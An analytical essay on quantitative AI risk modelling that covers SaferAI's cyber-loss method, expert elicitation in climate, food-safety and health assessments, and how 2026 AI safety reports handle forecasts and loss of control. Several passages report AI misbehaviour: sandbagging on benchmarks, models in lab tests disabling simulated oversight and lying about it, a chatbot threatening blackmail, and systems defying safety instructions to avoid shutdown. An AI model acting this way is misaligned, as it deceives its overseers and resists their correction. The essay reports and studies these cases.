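Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk for decades. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours. AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do, which leaves open how much harm would follow. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, for estimating that harm.

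### SaferAI's six steps

1. **Choose scenarios.** A scenario combines an attacker, a target and a method. Standard lists for cyberattacks give 560 combinations, so the modellers keep a small set of realistic ones, mostly types of attack that are already common.
2. **Break each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. The modellers split the probability into steps, such as getting into a network and gaining administrator rights.
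3. **Set a baseline.** They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, using crime statistics, case studies and an expert's review.
4. **Pick an indicator for each factor.** In practice this is a benchmark whose tasks they can rank by difficulty.
5. **Map the indicator to the factor.** Experts consider about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each one they answer a question like "If this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve, how likely would a criminal group using it be to write working malware?"
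6. **Combine the answers.** The factors form a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which factors depend on which. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and works out the loss. It repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation).

Within a scenario, the modellers multiply the probabilities of the steps an attacker must complete. If either of two routes is enough, with success probabilities a and b, the combined probability of success is a + b − ab, assuming the routes are independent.

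Murray and colleagues tested the expert review in step 3 by secretly altering three of the twelve probabilities in one model. The reviewer objected to all three. When they cut the chance of collecting a victim's files from 90% to 25%, he replied that he didn't expect this to be a significant obstacle. When they raised the chance of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, he wrote only that the estimates felt "a little high". This is encouraging but weak evidence. They had warned him that some values might be false, and the published log covers only the altered ones, so we can't tell how often he objected to genuine values.

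### A worked example

Here is a simplified model with three factors and invented numbers. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1,000 (500 to 2,000) | 2,000 (500 to 8,000) |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% (2.5% to 10%) | 8% (4% to 16%) |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 ($100,000 to $400,000) | $250,000 ($125,000 to $500,000) |
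| **Annual expected loss, median** | $10 million | $40 million |
| **90% interval** | $3 million to $33 million | $7 million to $218 million |
| **Mean** | $13 million | $68 million |

The median comes from multiplying the best guesses:

1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million

Multiplying the three lowest values would give $1.25 million and the three highest $80 million. But all three factors are unlikely to be at the same extreme at once, so the real interval is narrower. Suppose the uncertainties are independent and the logarithm of each factor follows a bell curve. (SaferAI uses a different family of curves.) Each baseline range runs from half the best guess to double it, which is ln 2 either way on the logarithmic scale. Independent spreads combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

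√(3 × (ln 2)²) ≈ 1.20, and e^1.20 ≈ 3.3

Dividing and multiplying $10 million by 3.3 therefore gives an interval of about $3 million to $33 million. The mean is higher than the median because the true value could be tens of millions of dollars above the estimate but less than $10 million below it.

The model also breaks the increase down by factor. AI doubles the number of attacks and multiplies the success rate by 1.6 and the damage by 1.25, a fourfold increase overall. On a logarithmic scale, the extra attacks account for half of the rise. The number of attacks contributes two thirds of the variance in the result with AI, so research on that factor would narrow the interval most.

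The interval describes uncertainty about the *average* annual loss. There is a 5% chance that the average exceeds $218 million, but losses in a single bad year could be far higher. The method paper's abstract gives "X% probability of >$Y in annual cyber damages" as an example of a claim the method supports, but the simulation leaves out variation from one year to the next. Murray and colleagues also expect to underestimate the total when a few enormous losses make up much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

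### The March 2025 pilot

SaferAI first tried step 5 on a single link, the chance that a criminal group already inside a large company's systems succeeds in creating and deploying malware. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used five puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles taken from competitions. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, a rough measure of difficulty. For the five chosen puzzles, these times ranged from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

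Professional forecasters had put the baseline at 25%. The experts raised that estimate to between 30% and 35% for the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% for a hypothetical model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

Those figures come from a two-hour online workshop. Of the twenty experts invited, only seven answered every question, and the team discarded answers from two who had misread the question. The participants worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same material. On the fourth puzzle, the three remaining members of one group chose 55% to 60%, and the two in the other both chose 33%. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from a model this good. The second thought that competition puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware has to work in a messy environment.

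Discussion may have widened this split. One member of the first group started at 40% and moved to 55% after hearing the others. Each group's answers are therefore closer to one independent opinion than to two or three.

Participants in the pilot also asked about details the question had left out: how strong the company's defences were, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle once or every time. The later method defines "can solve" as succeeding more than nine times in ten. Some participants had felt pushed to raise their estimates with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty, and the later panel still saw its tasks ranked by difficulty.

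### Nine experts and one ransomware model

For the full cyber study, Murray and colleagues built nine models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They added a second benchmark, BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that companies had paid people to find. The nine-person human panel, which they call a convenience sample, covered only ransomware against small companies, and simulated experts covered the rest. The panel followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion, and estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, for 50 estimates per round.

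The panel expected losses to rise steadily with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve. Its members disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and the disagreement over quantities grew as the tasks got harder. A few very high estimates dominate the combined result, and at least three quarters of the simulations gave a smaller increase in losses than the headline mean.

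Some answers suggest the task was too long or too hard. One expert's figure for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the baseline, and another expert gave the same answer at all five levels.

Across the nine models, estimated losses in seven scenarios were higher with the AI systems of October 2025 than without AI. They rose further for a hypothetical system that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario.

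In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to *reduce* the losses. The simulated experts' stated reason was that current tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, while the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ones, which lowers the mean. In the worked example, the expected annual loss would likewise fall from $13 million to $10 million if someone left all three baseline guesses unchanged but treated them as certain.

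They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present the results as a starting point for criticism.

### Asking for the parts or for the total

A government could skip the risk model and ask security experts a single question, such as how much ransomware will cost next year now that a certain AI system exists. Someone estimating the total can allow for effects that a fixed formula leaves out, such as more criminals joining in if attacks become very profitable, companies spending more on defence after large losses, and attackers running out of easy victims. An expert who is asked only for the chance that an attacker gains administrator rights can't include these effects in the answer.

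In the method paper, Murray and colleagues accept part of the objection. Experts often know how a whole stage of an attack usually turns out, and a model that lists the routes will miss some. But if each expert imagines a different route, their combined estimates may not describe any possible attack. The modellers therefore split a factor only until an expert can estimate it.

Splitting a risk estimate into parts is meant to help because people find narrow questions easier and because the parts show which step to defend. Narrow questions also make it easier to notice when two experts are picturing different attacks. However, agreement on the parts can be misleading. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about the total, they disagree about the formula, which the modeller chose. A report that gives only the modelled total would hide that disagreement.

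Whether it is more accurate to multiply estimates of each factor or to ask experts for the total depends largely on whether the errors in the factors cancel. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each of ten factors. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If all ten errors go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 58. A panel whose estimate of the total is usually within a factor of ten would do worse than the model in the first case and better in the second. People who overrate AI at one step of an attack probably overrate it at the others, so the errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

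Older research on elicitation, mostly from the 1980s and 1990s, tends to favour decomposition, but it may not carry over to models like these. To compare the two approaches directly, the analyst could ask each expert 50 questions about factors and then just one more question about the total, as with Carlsmith's premises and conclusion. A large gap between that answer and the formula's result would show that the formula leaves out something the expert considers important.

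### Do benchmark scores predict real attacks?

The method relies on expert judgement alone to link solving a puzzle to committing a crime, and the pilot's two groups disagreed about that link. Murray and colleagues concluded that building more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't help, and that researchers should test the steps of real attacks more directly.

The weakness is clearest for phishing, where criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. Current AI raised the estimated losses more in the amateur phishing scenario than in any other, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The simulated experts had to infer from hacking puzzles how well a model would write a personalised email. Their conclusion may be right, since language models write well, but the benchmark score is weak evidence for it.

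*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The paper treats benchmarks as most useful for showing that a capability exists, rather than for measuring how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. Participants preferred tests designed for a particular scenario and welcomed more realistic ones, such as the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses. Some SaferAI staff co-wrote the paper, so it is partly self-criticism.

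SaferAI replies that the better alternatives also have limits. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial in which state hackers attack intelligence targets with and without AI. Trials also measure only systems that already exist, whereas experts can say what they expect from a system that solves harder tasks than any current system can. This is a fair defence of using benchmarks as one input, but it doesn't show that the resulting estimates are accurate.

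### Factors that move together

The worked example treated the three uncertainties as independent. They could instead be perfectly correlated, so that if one factor is at the top of its range, the others are too. In that case, the median loss with AI stays at $40 million, but the interval widens to between $2.5 million and $640 million. The mean loss more than doubles, from $68 million to about $166 million, even though no expert's estimate of any factor has changed.

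SaferAI's simulation deals with part of this by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time. This preserves the very high totals that can come from an expert who is pessimistic about everything, which would be hidden if each factor were first averaged across the panel. But the simulation still draws that expert's factors independently of each other. The model also doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although Murray and colleagues note that more people would probably try if success were more likely.

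Modelling the link between every pair of factors quickly becomes impractical, because experts would have to estimate the strength of each one. Five factors have 10 pairs, and ten factors have 45. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates can add more uncertainty than they remove, which is a reason to prefer models with few factors.

The benchmark scores feed into every factor, so if they understate what an AI system can do, every estimate is too low. This could happen because testers didn't try hard enough to bring out the system's abilities, or because the system deliberately underperformed (known as sandbagging). Murray and colleagues expect that the probability of understated scores, once added to the model, would affect the result more than any other number in it.

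### Defenders adapt and benchmarks run out

The nine models assume that attackers adopt AI and defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster. In the worked example, if companies used AI to bring the success rate back down from 8% to 5%, the median loss would be $25 million instead of $40 million. The models also assume that criminals have full access to whatever the AI system can do, on the grounds that determined users could still get round the safeguards on leading AI models in 2025. If safeguards improve, the modellers would need to multiply by the probability of getting past them.

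A Bayesian network can include defences, and some of the people who wrote the workshop paper had proposed one that does. But a standard network can't contain loops, so it can't represent attackers and defenders responding to each other. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding time steps, simulating individual attackers and defenders, or rebuilding the models often. All of these take more data or more staff, and the workshop's participants thought the field was already short of resources.

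These omissions also make it unclear whether the total is too high or too low. Leaving out defenders and safeguards pushes the estimate up. Covering only some of the possible scenarios pushes it down, which is why the workshop paper suggests that many current methods give a lower bound. A regulator who doesn't know which effect is larger can't treat the figure as a minimum or a maximum, and setting a safety threshold requires something close to a maximum.

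Benchmarks become too easy as AI systems improve. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench tasks in tests from May 2024. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55%, which the cyber study used as its reference score. The study's "state of the art" results were a year old by October 2026. Once a system solves every task, the mapping from scores to risk gives the same result for that system and all its more capable successors. The modellers then have to choose a harder benchmark and ask the experts again, which takes each expert up to a month of part-time work for one scenario.

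The baseline has the opposite problem, because it depends on records of attacks carried out without AI, and these attacks become harder to identify as criminals build AI into their ordinary tools. Eventually, trials with volunteers may be the only way to measure what AI adds.

### Can anyone check the result?

Insurers can check a flood model against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be checked this way, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened. They suggest checking whether a model's results are stable, for example whether small changes to uncertain inputs alter the ranking of the factors, though stable results can still be wrong.

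They also recommend building several models with different structures. Two models' estimates of annual losses might differ by a factor of ten while both show that the same safeguard works better than another, which may be all a government needs to know. That agreement is weaker evidence if both models use the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

The cyber models make some testable predictions. One model implies that when AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more double-extortion attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues think the increase should be large enough for companies that track cybercrime to notice. A rise in attacks would be only modest support for the model, because criminals change tactics for many reasons while AI keeps improving. If criminals had access to AI systems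 that solved the whole benchmark and attacks did not rise, the modellers would have to revise their estimates. Murray and colleagues also hope to run a cleaner test by registering predictions before trials of how much AI helps attackers.

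## How climate, food-safety and health assessments admit expert judgement

Scientists in other fields also have to assess harms they can't observe yet, and some official bodies have written rules for using expert judgement in these assessments. Sea-level rise is the most useful case to study, because one assessment gives both physical models' results and experts' estimates for the same quantity and date.

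### Asking glaciologists about the ice sheets

The sea is rising because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts or slides into the ocean. Models predict the expansion well but are much less reliable for the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica, which would raise the sea by about 65 metres if they melted completely. Satellites have tracked their mass only since 1992, and nobody knows how quickly the parts that rest on the seabed could collapse. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, published sea-level projections that left out any future acceleration in ice flow because the models couldn't represent it.

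Bamber and Aspinall (2013), in *An expert judgement assessment of future sea level rise from the ice sheets*, tried to fill that gap with Cooke's classical model. They invited 26 experts. Fourteen answered in 2010, and 13 of those answered again in 2012. The pooled estimate was that the ice sheets would be adding 5.4 mm a year to sea level by 2100, with a 5% chance of 17.6 mm or more. To get a total, Bamber and Aspinall assumed that the rate would climb in a straight line from 0.9 mm a year:

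(0.9 + 5.4) ÷ 2 × 90 years ≈ 284 mm, or about 28 cm

They report 29 cm, with a 90% range of 10 to 84 cm. The experts hadn't supplied the straight line. Critics showed that the result also depended on other assumptions from outside the elicitation, such as the lowest value each distribution allowed. Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) replied in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments…"*.

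The study used only four seed questions, and Bamber and Aspinall concede that they would have liked more. Four questions are hardly enough to distinguish a good expert from a bad one. An expert whose 90% ranges miss half the true answers, equally often on the high and the low side, still gets a calibration score of about 0.25 with four questions. With 16, the same error rate gives a score of about 0.001.

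The next study did use 16. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, brought together 22 experts in 2018, at two-day workshops in Washington and near London. They asked about worlds 2°C and 5°C warmer than before industrialisation, so glaciologists didn't also have to guess how much the planet would warm. For each ice sheet, experts estimated how much snow it would gain, how much meltwater it would lose and how much ice would slide into the sea.

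They also estimated how these processes move together. For example, the team asked each expert, "If the flow of ice into the sea from Greenland turns out to be above your 95% quantile, what is the chance that meltwater will be too?" If the two are unrelated, the answer is 5%. The team asked about 13 of the 36 possible pairs within and between the ice sheets. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* (Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke, 2024) reanalysed the high-warming scenario and found that the chance of the ice sheets adding more than two metres to sea level by 2100 is 1% if the processes are independent, but 4.8% with the experts' links included.

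Bamber and colleagues discarded answers from two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or the baseline. Eight of the rest scored above the calibration cut-off of 0.01 and received weight. The cut-off that performed best on the seed questions would have left only two experts, so the team used 0.01 to keep people from both workshops. Those two still carry more than half the weight. In the reanalysis, one expects the ice sheets to add 79 cm to sea level on average under high warming, and the other expects 43 cm.

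| Sea-level rise from ice sheets by 2100 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bamber and Aspinall, warming of about 3.5°C | 29 cm | 10 to 84 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 2°C | 26 cm | 3 to 81 cm |
| Bamber and colleagues, 5°C | 51 cm | 7 to 178 cm |

The two studies asked different questions, so the comparison is rough. But the range for 2°C in the second study is about as wide as the range for 3.5°C in the first, after six years of better models and more satellite data. Researchers call this negative learning. Bamber and colleagues think the range widened because glaciologists had found new ways the ice could break up, so this doesn't mean the panel did badly.

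### Confidence and likelihood

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report uses two scales, confidence and likelihood. Confidence runs from very low to very high, and authors choose a level based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far studies and experts agree. Likelihood is a probability expressed in a fixed phrase, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

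Using two scales lets authors be sure of one part of a finding and unsure of another. In *Ocean, Cryosphere and Sea Level Change*, the report's chapter on sea level, Fox-Kemper, Hewitt and colleagues (2022) consider it very likely that the Atlantic current system that carries warm water north will weaken this century. They have high confidence in the direction of the change because they understand the processes behind it, but low confidence in any estimate of its size.

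The authors settle the confidence level by discussion rather than by formula. They have to explain their reasons, but they don't answer seed questions or give private estimates first. The confidence level determines how much weight an elicitation gets, so that weight depends on a less structured form of expert judgement than the elicitation itself.

### Model results and expert judgement in one chart

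In the IPCC's *AR6 WGI Chapter 09* (2021), Fox-Kemper and colleagues include an ice-sheet process in their "likely" ranges for sea-level rise only if they have at least medium confidence in how current models represent it. This rule excludes two kinds of instability. In one, ice resting on a seabed that slopes down inland keeps retreating once it starts. In the other, tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. With both excluded, they project a rise by 2100 of 0.38 m under very low emissions (likely range 0.28 to 0.55 m) and 0.77 m under very high emissions (0.63 to 1.01 m).

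The IPCC includes the 2019 elicitation in a second set of ranges, which it labels low confidence. It combines the elicitation with the model results and a model of collapsing ice cliffs, using a probability box that runs from the lowest of the low ends to the highest of the high ends. For high warming, the elicitation gave a central range of 79 to 174 cm after Bamber and colleagues added the other causes of sea-level rise, while the IPCC's models give 63 to 101 cm. A box around those two ranges alone runs from 63 to 174 cm, if one ignores a small difference in starting dates.

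With a probability box, assessors don't have to decide how much weight to give the experts relative to the models, as they would with an average. But adding a method can widen the box and never narrow it, even if the method is poor, and the box gives no probability for values inside it. It suits readers who mainly need to know how bad things could get. The IPCC warned in its summary for policymakers that a rise approaching two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. The IPCC's *AR6 Synthesis Report LR, Figure 3.4 Panel (a)* shows this storyline as a dashed red line outside the likely range.

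The separation can mislead readers. A city engineer who plans for at most 1.01 m has misread the range, because "likely" leaves up to a one in three chance of an outcome outside it, and the processes left out would mostly push the sea higher. Bamber and colleagues had made the same complaint about the previous report, which gave only likely ranges. Horton and Grandey describe models and elicitation as complementary, but note that planners have great difficulty with the result.

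Kurowicka and colleagues go further and call "deep uncertainty", the IPCC's term for processes on which experts can't agree on a model, a "fig leaf" for going back to unstructured discussion. That seems too strong, because the IPCC chapter printed the elicited numbers. They have a better case against the label itself, since it puts a panel tested on 16 questions in the same class as one disputed model of ice cliffs. The reply is that the questions tested the wrong thing. One seed question from the earlier study asked how much mass Iceland's main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10. Someone can answer that well and still know little about whether Antarctic cliffs will collapse. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes the general point that experts are hard to calibrate on things nobody has observed.

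The models and the experts are also less independent than they appear in the chart. Six of the 22 experts in the 2018 elicitation are listed as IPCC chapter authors, and another, Rob DeConto, helped build the ice-cliff model. Bamber and colleagues think the elicitation's high estimates probably reflect recent modelling papers, including the one on the ice-cliff model. So if the models and the experts had agreed, that would not have been two independent confirmations.

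### Food safety: every assessment states its uncertainty

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises the EU on risks from food, animal feed and plant pests. Its 2014 guidance on expert knowledge elicitation covers cases where a risk assessment needs a quantity for which data are missing or inadequate. Because a full elicitation is expensive, assessors reserve it for quantities that substantially affect the result.

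When a plant pest has never reached Europe, customs records show how much fruit arrives from countries that have it, but nobody has measured how fast it would spread through European orchards. The scientists who need an estimate define the question. A separate steering group chooses the experts and the protocol, and a third group runs the elicitation, so that the people who will use the answer don't control it. The guidance describes three protocols: the Sheffield method, Cooke's method and a version of Delphi. Afterwards the team documents the question, the choice of experts, their judgements and how it combined them, so that others can check the work or reuse the estimate.

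EFSA's 2018 guidance on uncertainty analysis applies to all its scientific assessments, including those without an expert elicitation. Assessors list the sources of uncertainty, then give a probability or range of probabilities for their conclusion, taking into account as many of these sources as they can. For smaller questions, they can use a quicker, "semi-formal" elicitation. For routine assessments that follow an accepted procedure with a built-in safety margin, they only have to check for anything unusual.

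Assessors also list whatever they couldn't quantify, and the probability they state holds only under the assumptions they made about those items. If they can't justify any probability, they must say so, and they may not use words such as "unlikely" that imply one.

EFSA adapted its phrases from the IPCC's, but the same word can cover a different range:

| Phrase | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
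| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |

A food scientist who calls something "unlikely" means its probability is at least 10%, while a climate scientist using the same word may mean 1%. Anyone who uses either field's probability scale for AI therefore has to print the scale with the results.

### Health: rating a model and filling gaps in trials

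The GRADE scheme has had guidance on models since 2021, when Jan Brożek and colleagues published an overview in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*. Guideline panels often need results that no trial provides, such as the lifetime effect of screening women for cervical cancer every five years instead of every three. Under the guidance, a panel first describes the ideal model for its question. It then looks for an existing model that comes close, combines the results of several, or builds its own.

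The panel rates the certainty of each outcome with the usual GRADE criteria, adapted to models. Risk of bias covers both the credibility of the model's structure and the certainty of the evidence behind its inputs, so a well-built model can't make up for weak evidence on an input that strongly affects the result. Disagreement between models without a good explanation counts as inconsistency, and inputs from a different population count as indirectness. By these criteria, SaferAI's ransomware model would get a low certainty rating for its estimated losses, because they depend heavily on the number of attackers, and the nine experts disagreed most about quantities of that kind.

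Health technology assessment, which informs whether a health service should pay for a treatment, uses expert elicitation more routinely. A drug company may have only two years of trial data when the decision depends on how long patients live. Suppose a cancer drug costs £30,000 more per patient than the existing treatment. If it adds 1.5 years of life in good health, each added year costs £20,000. If it adds 0.75 years, the cost per year is £40,000, and the health service might refuse to pay. So analysts ask oncologists to estimate how many patients out of 100 would be alive after five and ten years.

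Laura Bojke and colleagues published a reference protocol for expert elicitation in *Health Technology Assessment* in 2021, after finding that existing guidelines gave conflicting advice. They favour asking about things a clinician could observe, such as the number of survivors, over asking about the parameters of a statistical model. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses health technologies for England, prefers empirical evidence, but where there is none it prefers structured elicitation to informal opinion.

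Analysts then enter the full range of the oncologists' answers into the cost model, so uncertainty about survival produces a wide range of possible costs. The trial continues, and a few years later its results may show whether the oncologists were right.

### The rules they have in common

These bodies differ in detail, but four rules recur.

| | What triggers judgement | How judgement stays visible | Protocol | Limit on confidence |
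|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, sea level | Models leave out a process that could matter | Separately shaded ranges | Uses elicitations published by others | Low confidence, outside the likely range |
| EFSA | A needed quantity lacks adequate data | A record of each elicitation and a list of what is unquantified | Sheffield, Cooke or Delphi | No probability unless assessors can justify one |
| GRADE, models | No direct evidence on an outcome | A rating for each modelled outcome | GRADE criteria | Weak inputs lower the rating of the result |
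| Health technology assessment | Trials are missing or too short | Elicited inputs reported apart from trial data | Bojke's reference protocol, among others | Experts' full ranges go into the cost model |

The trigger stops assessors from using expert opinion in place of measurements they dislike. Separate reporting lets readers who distrust the experts see what evidence remains without their judgements. Fixing the protocol in advance makes it harder for assessors to look at the answers first and then choose the method that gives the one they prefer.

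The assessments differ most in how they limit confidence. The IPCC sets its limit by the kind of process being assessed, so expert estimates about ice cliffs could not have been included in the likely range, however well the experts scored. EFSA sets no such limit, so its assessors can give a high probability that rests largely on judgement if they show how they reached it. For decisions about rare disasters, the IPCC's rule is easier to enforce, but it risks leaving the outcomes that matter most outside the likely range, where they are shown less prominently.

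### Where the comparison with AI fails

Glaciologists disagree about how fast ice will move, but they agree that it obeys known laws of physics, and the total amount of ice limits how much it can add to sea level. Among the eight experts who received weight, the 95% quantiles for high warming ranged from just under 1 m to 2.1 m, roughly a factor of two. The two camps in the 2023 study of AI risk started with medians that differed by a factor of 250, and there is no accepted model of how AI systems cause harm that would bring them closer.

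The rules would therefore also work differently in an AI assessment. In the sea-level chapter, models supply the central estimate, and expert judgement widens the upper end. A model of AI misuse, such as SaferAI's, takes most of its numbers from experts, so if an AI assessment printed a "model" range next to an "expert" range, both would be mostly expert judgement. Climate assessors turn to experts for a few processes inside a system that they can otherwise model. An AI assessor would need experts at almost every step after the test results, so the trigger for using expert judgement would exclude very little, and the assessor would mark nearly everything low confidence.

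The seed question about Iceland concerned the same physical process as the target question, on a smaller scale, and researchers measure such things every year. Experts don't agree on any small, frequent event that involves the same process as an AI system escaping control, though the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 may be one. Even the glaciologists' seed questions barely covered collapsing cliffs, so climate science has the same problem to a lesser degree.

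**Scenarios.** Bamber and colleagues could fix the warming at 2°C or 5°C because everyone measures temperature the same way. The forecasting panel LEAP did something similar with "slow" and "rapid" AI progress, but two experts can read those descriptions differently. People also respond to warnings about AI by changing safeguards or laws, while an ice sheet doesn't respond to a forecast. (Greenhouse-gas emissions do depend on people, which is why climate assessors put them in the scenario and don't ask glaciologists to predict them.)

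The ice-sheet estimates can be partly checked well before 2100. On Bamber and Aspinall's straight-line projection, the ice sheets would be adding about 1.9 mm a year to sea level by 2030 in the median case and about 4.6 mm in the 95% case, a difference that satellites can measure. A fast start would quickly discredit the low estimates, though a slow one wouldn't rule out a sudden collapse later. For AI, another year without a catastrophe would do little to show whether the sceptics or the concerned group are right, because it is almost equally likely under both groups' estimates.

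## How AI risk assessments use these kinds of evidence now

The IPCC and EFSA have written rules on when to use expert judgement and how strongly authors may word findings based on it. Two international bodies published assessments of AI in 2026, and AI companies publish their own for each major model. These AI assessments all use forecasts, theory and expert judgement, but they don't share a scale of confidence.

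### Forecasts of capabilities to 2030

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues use extrapolated trends, expert forecasts and scenarios to discuss what AI may be able to do by 2030.

The computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The section's summary says it could grow 125-fold by 2030, while its main text says roughly 3,000-fold. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, the first over three years (5³ = 125) and the second over five (5⁵ = 3,125). The section doesn't give the starting dates, so the figures are easy to misquote.

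Another trend is the length of software task that AI agents complete 80% of the time. It was about 30 minutes and had been doubling every seven months, so Bengio and colleagues project that agents will complete tasks lasting several days by 2030. They warn that an 80% success rate is too low for many jobs and that the test tasks are tidier than real work. But they use a single doubling time, and the result depends heavily on it. Over four years, doubling every seven months turns 30 minutes into about 58 hours, or seven working days, while doubling every four months turns it into about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

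One official assessment cites forecasts about mathematics by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. They gave AI a 50% chance of solving 55% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult benchmark, by 2027, and the same chance of solving 75% by 2030. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published five months after that assessment, gives the best score on FrontierMath's first three tiers as 88%. The two sets of problems may not match exactly, but the 2030 forecast was probably out of date within months of the assessment's publication.

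In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts and superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would soon compress six years of advances into two. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Bengio and colleagues add that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperforms people on month-long research projects. They don't specify which group they mean, but it is presumably the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already 20% without that assumption.

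The scenarios come from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. By 2030, AI progress could have stalled, slowed, continued or accelerated, and each scenario has a historical parallel. Stalled progress would resemble the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off. Accelerating progress would resemble DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020. Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible but give no probabilities because experts disagree about which is most likely.

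That describes the disagreement fairly, but it gives a planner little to go on, because "plausible" could mean a 3% chance or a 60% chance. Later in the same section, Bengio and colleagues write that developments since the previous edition have been largely consistent with rapid progress. This is some evidence against a stall, but they present the scenarios as if it made no difference.

### Loss of control without a number

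The section on loss of control covers scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention given how severe they could be. They attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them.

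The assessments that refer to "some experts" give no probability. There is good reason to omit one, since published figures range from well under 1% to over 20% depending on whom researchers ask and how. But "some experts" could mean a handful or half the field, and readers can't tell from the wording that the median researcher in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment.

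The theory is handled better. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for losing control and sort the evidence under them, much as a premise-by-premise review would:

- **Capability.** Current systems show early signs but fall short. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But agents lose track of long tasks, and they can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for copies of themselves.
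- **Propensity.** Some systems already behave in ways nobody intended. One user reported that an early version of a leading chatbot had sent them a message threatening blackmail. It is unclear whether such cases foreshadow more harmful behaviour.
- **Deployment.** The danger depends on how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. Commercial pressure may lead companies to loosen those limits.

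A critic can therefore see which condition is missing. However, Bengio and colleagues come close to a verdict only on the first condition. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say whether today's behaviour would scale up to a loss of control, but they don't explain how much a laboratory result should count for or against that. They used evidence published before December 2025, so the attack on Hugging Face, which bears on both propensity and deployment, came too late to include.

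### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel in 2025 to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel promises a balanced analysis, which it defines as "evaluating empirical data without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". It makes several claims for which there are no data yet, but doesn't say how to treat them.

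Its wording on loss of control is stronger than that of Bengio and colleagues. It states that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy, and that current oversight can't manage this risk adequately. It also reports that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, but it doesn't describe what the systems had been told to do. A reviewer would need that detail to judge how much the result shows about how systems behave under ordinary instructions.

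These two official assessments agree, but the later one is closer to a partial update of the earlier one than to an independent review, so their agreement is weaker support than it would otherwise be. Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other, at least two more people worked on both, and the panel repeatedly cites the earlier document.

The panel uses expert elicitation in its section on the economy. Published estimates of AI's effect range from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. The panel uses a large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters as a reference point for this range. Climate assessors instead take their central estimate from models and use experts to widen the upper end. The panel doesn't explain why the survey should carry more weight than the models.

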